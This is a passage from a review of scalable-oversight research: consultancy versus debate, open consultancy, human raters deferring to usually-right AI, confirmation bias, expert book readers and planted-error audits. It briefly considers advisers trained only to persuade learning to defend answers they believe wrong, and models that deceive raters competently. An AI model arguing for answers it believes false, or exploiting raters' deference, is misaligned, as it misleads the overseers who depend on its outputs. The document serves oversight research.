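The researchers suspect that these questions were harder. They had selected from existing sessions in which the model always received the same instructions, so different instructions can't explain the result. But a model may also argue better for an answer it chose itself. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing arguments for the same wrong option on the same question, some from a model that chose the option and some from a model that was assigned it. Until someone does, an assigned-side rate is best read as a measure of how raters cope with a particular adviser, not as an estimate of how many of its real mistakes they would approve.

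### Letting the adviser choose its side

Few people outside these experiments would consult a model that is wrong half the time. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger objects that this error rate makes consultancy too easy for debate to beat. He proposes letting the model choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible.

Suppose the case for the right answer to a question convinces raters 60% of the time and the case for the wrong answer 40%. If the adviser is assigned an answer at random, raters will be right 60% of the time. But an adviser that chooses its answer and is rewarded for each approval does best by always defending the right one, and a user who knows this can accept its choice without listening to the argument. The rater's errors then matter only during training, where they average out. Roger gave a 70% probability that, with training, letting the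 adviser choose would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

The proposal works only if the truth is easier to argue. If the wrong answer had the 60%, the same training would teach the adviser to defend it every time. Khan replied that there is no reason to expect truth to have this advantage in consultancy. A lone adviser could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, and a rater who heard nothing else might accept it. In debate, the rater has to compare the cases for both answers.

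The human studies partly support each view. Raters approved more right answers than wrong ones in Michael's and Rahman's consultancies, which favors Roger's view. In Carro's, they approved about as many wrong answers as right ones. Even if raters favor right answers on average, the wrong answer may be more convincing on many questions, and training would do harm on those questions.

One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the forced sides in a reply to Roger's post. The researcher wrote that nobody intended to answer real questions this way. The purpose was to measure how much information a rater gains from each method, which is easiest to see when the rater starts with none. If the adviser were known to be right 90% of the time, a rater could get 90% by approving everything. Raters who approved 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in Michael's human consultancies,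 would get only 85%, so their judgment would seem to have lowered accuracy. Real raters would probably also change how often they approve answers once they knew that the AI was usually right. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the adviser may also choose its side. Roger accepted that forced sides are useful for finding out whether debate works at all.

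Kenton and colleagues made roughly that comparison, and they also call the 50/50 version a weak baseline. Gemini chose the right answer on 88% of the questions that came with an article. In open consultancy, the AI judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. On questions with an article, open consultancy still had the higher overall accuracy, because wrong choices were rare. A developer would therefore prefer debate only if they cared much more about approving wrong answers than about rejecting right ones.

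In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger replied that he sees open consultancy as a way to find out what an AI believes, and that it was never meant to catch the AI's mistakes.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both sides chose their positions. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points in three of five pairs of models, with little change in how many right answers the judge rejected. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the debate didn't help. Debate can therefore reduce false positives even when neither model has to defend an answer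 it rejects, although the judges were again AI models.

It is still unknown whether an adviser that picks its own side and is trained only to convince would learn to defend answers it believes are wrong, which is Roger's main question. He notes that ordinary RLHF is already close to open consultancy. The 2024 RLHF experiment could have tested this question, but its model had seen too little of each passage to know which answer was right.

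## Raters who know that the AI is usually right

In most consultancy experiments the adviser is wrong half the time, so a rater who always agrees with it will be right only half the time. In ordinary use people expect an AI to be right much more often, and agreeing with it is an easy way to be right. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly. A rater who approves every answer without reading it will also be right 75% of the time, but will approve every wrong answer, a false-positive rate of 100%. This habit, known as deference, makes overall accuracy a poor measure of whether people can catch an AI's mistakes.

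### Three raters with the same accuracy

The table shows three imaginary raters who each judge 100 answers, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential rater | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 100% |
| Careful rater | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 40% |
| Strict rater | 50 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 75% | 0% |

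Both raters give the same number of correct verdicts, but a developer who needs to find the model's mistakes would get all 25 from the strict rater and none from the deferential one.

To score higher than someone who approves every answer, a rater must reject more wrong answers than right ones. The careful rater rejects 15 of each, so the checking does not improve the score.

Raters who know that the AI is usually right can be accurate on most questions by approving every answer. Experimenters can detect this by reporting results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. The results for wrong answers are less precise, because a realistic model gives few of them.

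### An unreliable assistant in 2022

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment at Anthropic that had an encouraging result. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems in a way that still works when they are better at the task than their supervisors. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes. The experiment followed a proposal called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers only for grading.

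Half of the experiment used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level, and the other half used QuALITY with a limit of five minutes per question. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and 100 different ones without it.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
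| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who used the assistant scored higher than they did unaided, and higher than the model's best score alone. The majority votes, which were weighted by confidence, scored higher still.

These figures leave out one person per task. The two had scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best score, so it could do little to help them. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible in real use. This feedback seems to have mattered little, since their average accuracy rose by less than a percentage point between the first and second halves of the work.

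The participants described some ways they checked the assistant's answers. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for that quotation in the passage. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between so that the assistant couldn't repeat itself. One person found it useful to ask for background facts before an answer, so as not to "get primed into believing false answers".

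People were still often sure of wrong answers. The combined vote was right on 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY questions where it reached 99% confidence, the highest possible.

The main results are not split by whether the model was right, but they set a rough limit on deference. The model alone gets 66.9% of QuALITY questions right, and people using it get 76.8%. Even if these people accept all of the model's right answers, they must be right on at least about 30% of the questions it misses. This calculation ignores differences between the samples of questions, and it can't show whether people noticed the mistakes or already had the answers.

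### Answering what one knows

After going back to the transcripts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that on MMLU, many people may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. A person and a model working this way can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never evaluates an argument.

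Their evidence is the length of the conversations. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A replication with a stronger model found a larger gap, with 3.6 messages before right answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. On QuALITY, the original data showed almost no difference, with averages of 4.53 messages before right answers and 4.54 before wrong ones.

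This is indirect evidence. A hard question will usually lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, whatever strategy people use. A simple calculation from the published averages makes the explanation more plausible, though. If people guess among the four options whenever they don't know the answer, then an unaided score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they use that knowledge and otherwise accept the model's answer, which is right 57.2% of the time:

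43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%.

They actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model probably does worse than average on questions that people can't answer, and people don't always know what they know. But it means people could have reached this MMLU score without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

The strategy could have helped somewhat on QuALITY, although Recchia and colleagues argue that it would have been useless because nobody could finish the story in five minutes. Unaided people scored 48.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found some answers by skimming. The same calculation gives 72% for people who answer what they find and defer on the rest. People using the model scored 76.8%, so checking quotations, as they described doing, may also have helped. The QuALITY result is therefore the better evidence that people can make good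 use of an unreliable model, although it comes from four people and 100 questions.

The strategy fails as a form of oversight because raters who use it approve every mistake on questions they don't know the answer to. It also stops raising accuracy once a model can correctly answer every question its raters can.

### Chatting with GPT-3.5

Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments in which people would have little knowledge of their own to rely on. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone has learned.

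The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person got four questions, of which GPT-3.5 had already answered three correctly and one incorrectly. Participants were told in the instructions that the assistant was right most of the time, but not always. They estimated the probability that each option was correct, questioned the assistant for as long as they liked without using the internet, and then gave a new estimate. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

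Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting GPT-3.5's original answers (p = 0.007). The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) also examines the 72 cases in which participants ended up right although the AI's original answer was wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, this number gives an approximate split.

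| | AI originally right | AI originally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 576 | 192 |
| Participant ends with the right answer | about 473 (82%) | 72 (37.5%) |
| Participant does not | about 103 (18%) | 120 (62.5%) |

The false-positive rate was therefore at most 62.5%. It may have been a little lower, because participants who stayed at 50% also counted as not having the right answer. Participants approved about 82% of right answers, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. They avoided 72 of the AI's mistakes but failed to approve about 103 of its right answers, and this difference of 31 judgments is why they scored four points lower than the AI.

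Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the live conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. Without those cases, participants failed to reach the right answer up to 70% of the time. In four more, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. One participant broke the rules by using an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful from the assistant. In the other 40 cases, about a fifth of the original 192, people made the AI contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly on a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

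Half of the participants also had to read two arguments by the AI, one for each option, before they began the conversation. Overall accuracy was 73% in this group and 69% in the other, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much participants improved. But on the questions the AI had originally answered wrongly, the group that read the arguments did clearly better (p < 0.001).

With about 96 such cases in each group, the benefit would have to be at least 23 percentage points or so to be that significant in a simple comparison. Participants rejected 72 of the wrong answers in total, so a difference of that size would mean they accepted about half with the arguments and about three-quarters without them. Because wrong answers made up only a quarter of the questions, this would change overall accuracy by less than six points, which a study of this size could easily miss. The researchers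 had not committed to this comparison in advance, so it is exploratory and needs to be repeated.

The group without arguments had the better Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. These participants mostly trusted the AI and were confident in its answers, which were right on three questions out of four. A score that rewards honest probabilities can therefore still reward deference when it is averaged over right and wrong answers.

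### Twenty minutes of research

People in that experiment had no outside source to check the AI against. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes per question searching the web, without using other AI systems. GPT-4 answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly.

For each question, participants estimated the probability of the two options three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading its answer and reasoning, and after their own research. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 that they could look up to test its answer.

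Participants' final accuracy was 74% without these suggestions and 73% with them, about what they could have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4 and doing no research. If they approved 85% to 90% of right answers, they must have approved about 59% to 74% of wrong ones to average 74%.

Recchia and colleagues found that participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their chart shows this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds a participant assigns to an answer. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. We can use the published averages to calculate roughly how much confidence rose from the first estimate to the last.

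Call the average movement toward GPT-4's answer R when GPT-4 was right and W when it was wrong. In the group without suggestions, log-odds on the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average. Movement toward a wrong answer is movement away from the correct one, so

0.75 × R − 0.25 × W = 1.17.

In the researchers' statistical model, R exceeds W by 0.72. Solving the two equations gives an R of about 1.98 and a W of about 1.26. A participant who began at 50% would on average end at 88% confidence in GPT-4's right answers and 78% in its wrong ones. For the group with suggestions, the same calculation gives a lower R, 1.75, but almost the same W, 1.25. This fits the researchers' finding that the two groups moved equally far toward wrong answers.

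These figures are approximate. They assume the 0.72 refers to the whole change from the first estimate to the last. Part of that change came from reading GPT-4's answer before the research began.

On average, the research more than doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer, but this alone doesn't show that the research was useful. Because GPT-4 is usually right, people who become more confident in all its answers will also, on average, become more confident in the correct ones. Someone who added 1 to the log-odds of GPT-4's answer on every question, without checking anything, would raise the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.5.

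### Is it confirmation bias?

The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Several participants said they had become more certain of the AI's answer because they had found nothing against it. One participant, who was wrong, wrote, "AI answer aligned with my research."

Finding no objection is some evidence that an answer is right, so a sensible rater will become more confident in some wrong answers. But confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure that an answer is right, and research finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise the rater's confidence to 83%, and finding one should lower it to 27%. The rater's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 60%. In the experiment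 it rose, so participants must have given too much weight to whatever seemed to support GPT-4, or the web must have been unusually misleading on these questions.

The second possibility is hard to rule out with only 12 wrong answers. The 106 participants judged them nearly 1,300 times, but more participants can't make up for a small set of questions. Some participants also lacked the background to understand what they found. One wrote that the legal material was too difficult and that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

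Ten people did the web research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, no worse than those who had the AI's help, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 among people who had seen GPT-4's answer without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, and two scored only 50% and 58%.

A standard deviation of 4 points is smaller than the 6 or so that luck alone would produce if every participant had a 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly. Scores this close together suggest that most participants missed the same questions, as they would if they were all following the same AI. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be confident of this.

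GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answers were mediocre. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 marked as high priority. In an early wave of 67 participants, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without, at 72% and 74%. The difference disappeared in a later wave, after the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions. Even with the bonus, confidence in wrong answers rose during the research.

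Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to simple methods and two-option questions, and reveal little about stronger methods such as multi-turn debate. They also knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a new oversight method than by listening to a modern model that chooses which answer to argue for.

### Two suggestions from GPT-5-mini

A newer experiment included long passages and a stronger model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's mistakes differ enough from AI's that combining the two beats either alone. The experiment used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including 300 from QuALITY's HARD subset. More than 400 people with experience in checking AI output answered the questions without assistance, with at least three people per question. GPT-5-mini wrote 20 responses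 to each question, and its most frequent answer counted as its choice.

On the 180 HARD questions set aside for testing, individual raters were right 51.5% of the time, their majority answer 61.1%, and GPT-5-mini 80.6%. The raters did much better than guessing but much worse than the careful readers in the original QuALITY study, whose majority answer was right 89.1% of the time. Lack of time probably explains much of the difference. Xu's raters completed an average of 18 questions from all the sources in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each.

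The researchers tried several rules for handing a question to people when the AI was unsure. Across eight of the sources, the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, and on QuALITY none of the rules improved on GPT-5-mini when the human answer was a majority vote. The rules helped so little because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and because GPT-5-mini's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

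Xu and colleagues then showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was least confident about, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, drawn from eight of the sources, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They split this result by whether the AI's first choice, the most frequent of its 20 responses, was correct.

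| | Raters alone | Raters shown two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own choice right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI's own choice wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The gain was significant for the questions the AI got right (p = 0.006) but not for those it got wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance. That is plausible, but one significant result and one nonsignificant result don't prove that the gains differ. The measured difference is 12 points, and the published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

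Raters' use of the suggestions is more direct evidence. They adopted one of the AI's two answers 77% of the time when its own choice was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 61% overstates the false-positive rate, because 22% of those adopted suggestions were correct, presumably because the AI had also offered the right answer as an alternative. Raters therefore accepted a wrong suggestion in about 48% of the judgments where the AI's own choice was wrong. They also tended to favor whichever answer came first, even when the second was correct.

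Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving a reader of a long story a specific idea to look for. On the 16 QuALITY questions in this set, individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, though GPT-5-mini alone got 62.5%. In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. The majority answer under that method was also right on 62.5% of the same 16 questions, but the AI handled 99.5% of the parts itself across the QuALITY questions, so the score essentially reflects the AI's accuracy.

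GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025. Much stronger models existed by late 2026, and it is even harder for a rater to improve on deferring to them.

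## Expert readers for books and specialist answers

Raters have less reason to defer to an AI when they know the subject themselves. For questions about a story, that mainly means having read the story carefully. Unlike doctors, who can apply the same training to every patient, raters have to acquire this expertise again for each new text, even if they have a literature degree.

Job titles such as teacher or editor are weak evidence that someone will judge answers well. Many of the Upwork raters in the 2024 RLHF experiment had such backgrounds, yet with three minutes per question they misjudged 43% of answers even from the model before RLHF. The Mechanical Turk workers who validated QuALITY had only passed a reading test, but they read every passage in full and agreed with the label about nine times in ten. The comparison is rough, because the Upwork raters also had to resist persuasive arguments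 for wrong answers. Still, time spent reading probably explains much of the difference.

### People who had already read the book

Reading time is a much bigger obstacle for whole books, so two 2024 research projects hired people who had already read the books for pleasure.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied AI-written summaries of books. They asked freelancers on Upwork which recent books they had read, hired 14 native English speakers, and bought 26 of the books they had listed. Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into separate claims. The raters were paid $200 per book to label each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and to give reasons and quotations. They were instructed to have read the whole book closely before starting, and could search the text as they worked. The work took about 11 hours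 per book.

For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) recruited readers in a similar way but had them write claims. Each pair in their dataset, NoCha, contains a true and a false claim about the same event, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

| | FABLES | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 26 | 67 |
| Average length | 121,000 tokens | 127,000 tokens |
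| Readers | 14 | 23 |
| Material | 3,158 claims from AI summaries | 1,001 pairs of claims, mostly written by readers |
| Cost | $5,200 | $3,330 |
| Claims checked by a second reader | 115, from 2 books | 152, from 6 books |
| Agreement with the second reader | 91.3% | 97.4% |

NoCha's $3,330 budget excludes about 160 hours of work by each of two researchers, who reviewed the claims and discussed them with the writers. It also excludes the time spent reading the books, which Karpinska and colleagues estimate at a minimum of eight to ten hours for an average book. At the writers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, paying someone to read each of the 67 books would have cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, or three to six times the budget.

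The 91.3% agreement in FABLES overstates the raters' reliability, because most of the claims were true and two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62 out of 1. If we treat the labels as simply right or wrong, and assume both raters rejected the same number of claims, these figures imply that each rejected about 15 of the 115 claims, but only ten were rejected by both. By this rough calculation, someone who has read the book will accept about a third of the claims that another reader rejects.

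NoCha's readers agreed more often partly because the writers had to make every claim indisputably true or false, and the researchers then reviewed each one several times. AI statements are often vague or partly true, so FABLES is the better guide to how readers would judge real AI output, though its agreement figure comes from only two books.

People also forget or confuse what they have read. In one NoCha disagreement, the second reader thought a couple had been engaged for three years. They had been together for three years but engaged for two, a detail the book mentions once. In another, the original writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with its film version, so the answer key was wrong. The writers included a former English professor and someone with a doctorate in English literature, but such credentials can't rule out these mistakes.

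### Errors that only the whole book reveals

Four readers judged how much of the book someone would need in order to check each of 121 NoCha pairs. They said one or two sentences would be enough for 12.4% of the pairs and a longer passage for 39.7%, while the other 47.9% required evidence from across the book. By comparison, QuALITY's validators judged at least a third of the passage necessary in only about a quarter of their responses on HARD questions.

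One NoCha claim about Kristen Perrin's novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder* says that a woman who disappeared in 1966 was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. Much later, in the present-day chapters, John tells a young woman that he is her grandfather, which settles the question. A rater who searched for the pregnancy and read only those scenes would probably reject the claim, although it is true. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the whole book available and still rejected it, on the grounds that the text never explicitly names the father.

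In FABLES, Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims and found that refuting about half of them required indirect reasoning. The book directly contradicted only 37%. One rater could tell immediately whether a claim about a theme was true but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. The quotations raters found often lacked the context a new reader would need. GPT-4-Turbo was worse at recognizing unfaithful claims when it had the raters' quotations than when it had the entire book. Readers therefore can't easily pass on their expertise by giving someone else a few quotations.

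Karpinska and colleagues continued to expand NoCha after the first version. By the time they published the paper, they had added about ten books. They also put more emphasis on claims that require long stretches of text and kept only the writers who had produced the best claims. But this way of recruiting depends on what people already read, and both collections consist largely of popular genres such as romance, fantasy and mystery. A company that wants to check an AI's answers about a confidential contract will usually have to pay someone to read it.

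### Specialists and their mistakes

For scientific questions, raters can already know much of what they need to judge an answer. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right in validation, while skilled non-experts got 34% with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question.

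The expert score rises to 74% after an adjustment that the two papers describe differently. Rein's team discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized in retrospect, whereas *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* refers to questions the experts found flawed, which would put the error in the answer key. By Rein's account, expert raters made avoidable mistakes on about one question in eleven, even in a field they knew well.

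Choosing an option is also easier to score than checking a long solution. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors. The experts marked them in several ways:

- In medicine, two clinicians evaluated each of GPT-4 Turbo's long answers to exam questions.
- In law, surgery and Lojban, two or three experts reviewed every sentence of AI-written arguments. The researchers labeled a sentence flawed if at least two experts objected to it, and correct if none did.
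- In programming, two programmers judged each program and then two AI arguments about it, one for and one against its correctness.
- For theorem problems and the hardest GPQA questions, reviewers checked and revised AI-written flawed solutions, and recorded the first wrong step.

To test how well experts do this task, the researchers compared additional experts' verdicts with these labels. In programming, they compared the two original programmers' verdicts with each other. The table shows the results from the longer 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, converted into true-positive and false-positive rates. The last column shows how often the expert described the same error as the answer key.

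| Material | Who judged it | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Same error described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | one clinician | 92% | 56% | 34% |
| Sentences about law | one lawyer | 96% | 18% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | one expert speaker | 99% | 13% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | majority of three clinicians | 92% | 10% | 85% |
| Arguments about programs | one programmer | 93% | 8% | 60% |
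| Programs | one programmer | 99% | 2% | not tested |

Programmers did best, probably because they could back up their verdicts with test cases. The figures for law, surgery and Lojban somewhat overstate human performance because the researchers left out sentences that only one of the original experts had objected to. These made up about a fifth of the sentences in law and surgery and 16% in Lojban. The theorem and GPQA sets have no human result for comparison, because finding more qualified people was too difficult and expensive.

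The last column shows that experts may correctly reject an answer for a reason other than the one in the answer key. Programmers also found faults in the reasoning of 323 of the 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict on a program. Two programmers' comments on such an argument described the same fault only 26% of the time. An AI model decided whether the descriptions matched, so some of the disagreement may come from its grading.

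### When experts disagree

The clinicians' 56% false-positive rate was measured on questions that Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose to be hard for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 80% of the 319 incorrectly. The clinicians could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

The two clinicians assigned to each question chose the same one of its five options only 61% of the time. Individual clinicians matched the exam's answer key on 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The researchers excluded these from testing because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong, or whether the British-trained clinicians were applying different standards from the American exam's.

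Experts can also disagree about the rules themselves, as two reviewers did over Lojban. One objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both options broke a rule of sentence construction. The other, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking this rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. A vote can settle the label in such cases, but an outvoted rater may still have a good argument.

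Expectations may also affect expert judgment. After 149 of the medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right only 20% of the time on this set. The clinician who judged every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians barely changed. The later questions were different, so the warning may not have caused the improvement.

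In the 2026 results, the best AI model described the error given in the answer key for 80% of flawed medical answers, compared with 34% for the outside clinician. In law, surgery and Lojban, the best models told correct sentences from flawed ones about as well as the human experts did. A single expert is therefore no longer a safe standard for judging AI answers in these fields.

### Shortening the reading

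If careful reading costs too much, developers can show raters selected passages or an AI's explanation instead. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested both with 162 people from Prolific, 54 in each of three groups. Participants checked 15 short AI answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but incorrect ones that the researchers had told a model to write.

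The first group had the full article. The second had only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, chosen by BM25, a standard search formula. The third had an explanation from an AI model.

Irons and colleagues report time, accuracy and approval. The other rows follow from these, because the researchers fixed the share of wrong answers. If F is the false-positive rate, then

approval rate − accuracy = 30% × (2F − 1).

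For the group with explanations, the difference is 5.7 points, which gives an F of about 60%.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Approval rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| True-positive rate | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
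| Criterion | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read explanations accepted far more wrong answers. Their d′ was nearly the same as in the other groups, so the explanations seem to have made them more lenient without much affecting their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also had more trust in the AI that had written the answers, but were no more confident in their own judgments.

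The instructions may have added to this leniency. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that model to justify every answer, right or wrong. Although it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, its explanations were closer to consultancy than to an independent check. An AI that was free to reject answers might have misled people less.

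The three paragraphs cut the time per judgment by more than a quarter without increasing the false-positive rate. But people rejected more right answers, perhaps because the excerpts lacked the evidence. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, accuracy was highest with the full text, though the difference from the excerpts could be due to chance.

Excerpts are likely to be less useful for a book. Karpinska and colleagues used the same search formula to select excerpts from novels for GPT-4o, which then judged pairs of claims about each novel. With five excerpts, GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in 47% of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two, but in only 26% of those that depended on the whole book. Guessing would give 25%. With 50 excerpts, about a sixth of a book on average, the figures rose to 73% and 41%. The test involved an AI, and only about 15 pairs depended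 on a sentence or two, but a person would face the same difficulty if the excerpts left out part of the evidence.

### Time, fatigue and help from AI

Having raters read a full passage can cost less per answer than giving them a short time limit, if each rater answers many questions about the passage, as QuALITY's validators do. Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour, takes 17 minutes to read a QuALITY passage, and then spends two minutes on each answer. One answer per passage would cost $6.33, but 20 answers would cost 95 cents each. A rater who gets three minutes and a new passage for every answer costs $1.00 per answer. However, answers about the same passage provide less independent evidence than answers about different passages.

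Longer sessions also tire people. The FABLES raters needed about two hours for each summary, so Kim and colleagues let them save their work and return to it later. If tired raters become more lenient, as factory inspectors do late in a shift, whichever model's answers come last will seem more convincing. However, a rater who returns to a text knows it better and may catch more errors. Kim's team showed the summaries in random order, which spreads both effects across the models.

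Raters can still remember their earlier verdicts. Kim and colleagues compared the first and last summaries that raters had judged for five books and found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning. Raters had given both claims in every pair the same label. This suggests that they were not labeling carelessly, but a rater who misremembered the plot would also be consistent. An experimenter can avoid the problem of remembered verdicts by giving each question to a rater only once, as Wen and colleagues did.

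Raters who secretly use AI are harder to guard against. If they paste the question into a chatbot, the experiment measures the chatbot's false-positive rate instead of theirs. Bonuses for accuracy make using a chatbot more tempting, since even GPT-5-mini was far more accurate than unaided raters on QuALITY's HARD questions. Requiring written reasons and quotations helps less than it used to, because a chatbot can supply those too. Supervised sessions are safer but cost more. Experimenters can also check whether raters' mistakes match those of popular chatbots unusually often, though such a pattern can't prove any one person cheated.

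Finally, an experimenter might replace one expert with a majority vote of several ordinary readers, but this works only if most of them can spot the error. If five raters each had an independent 41% chance of approving any wrong answer, the rate before RLHF in the 2024 experiment, a majority would approve 33% of wrong answers. At 65%, the rate after RLHF, a majority would approve 76%, so voting would make the result worse. For errors that mislead most hurried raters, the money is better spent on one person who reads the whole text.

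## Planted errors and correcting an approval rate

Having an expert check every answer gives the false-positive rate directly, but few developers can afford it. A cheaper method is to plant a serious mistake in some answers, mix them with the ordinary answers that raters judge, and count how many of the altered answers the raters approve. If they approve 45 out of 100, the estimated false-positive rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 55%.

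Planting errors works without a full answer key because an answer with a serious planted mistake is wrong whatever else it contains. Starting from answers that an expert has approved still helps, since a rater may otherwise reject an altered answer because of some other mistake. The true-positive rate, the share of right answers that raters approve, is harder to measure because no edit can guarantee that an answer is right. Experts first have to confirm that a set of answers is right.

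The planted errors should be few. If 400 of 1,000 answers are already wrong, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong answers from 40% to 43%, which raters will hardly notice. Adding 500 would raise it to 60%, and raters might become stricter in response.

### Misleading summaries and inserted bugs

OpenAI researchers used planted errors in two experiments on whether AI can help people find flaws. In the first, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors read passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens and summarized one aspect of each, such as a story's setting. They wrote an honest summary and another that was clearly wrong, but whose flaw would take a reader a long time to find. Some of the wrong summaries contradicted a hard-to-find detail, and others left out something important. The contractors also recorded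 the flaw they had planted.

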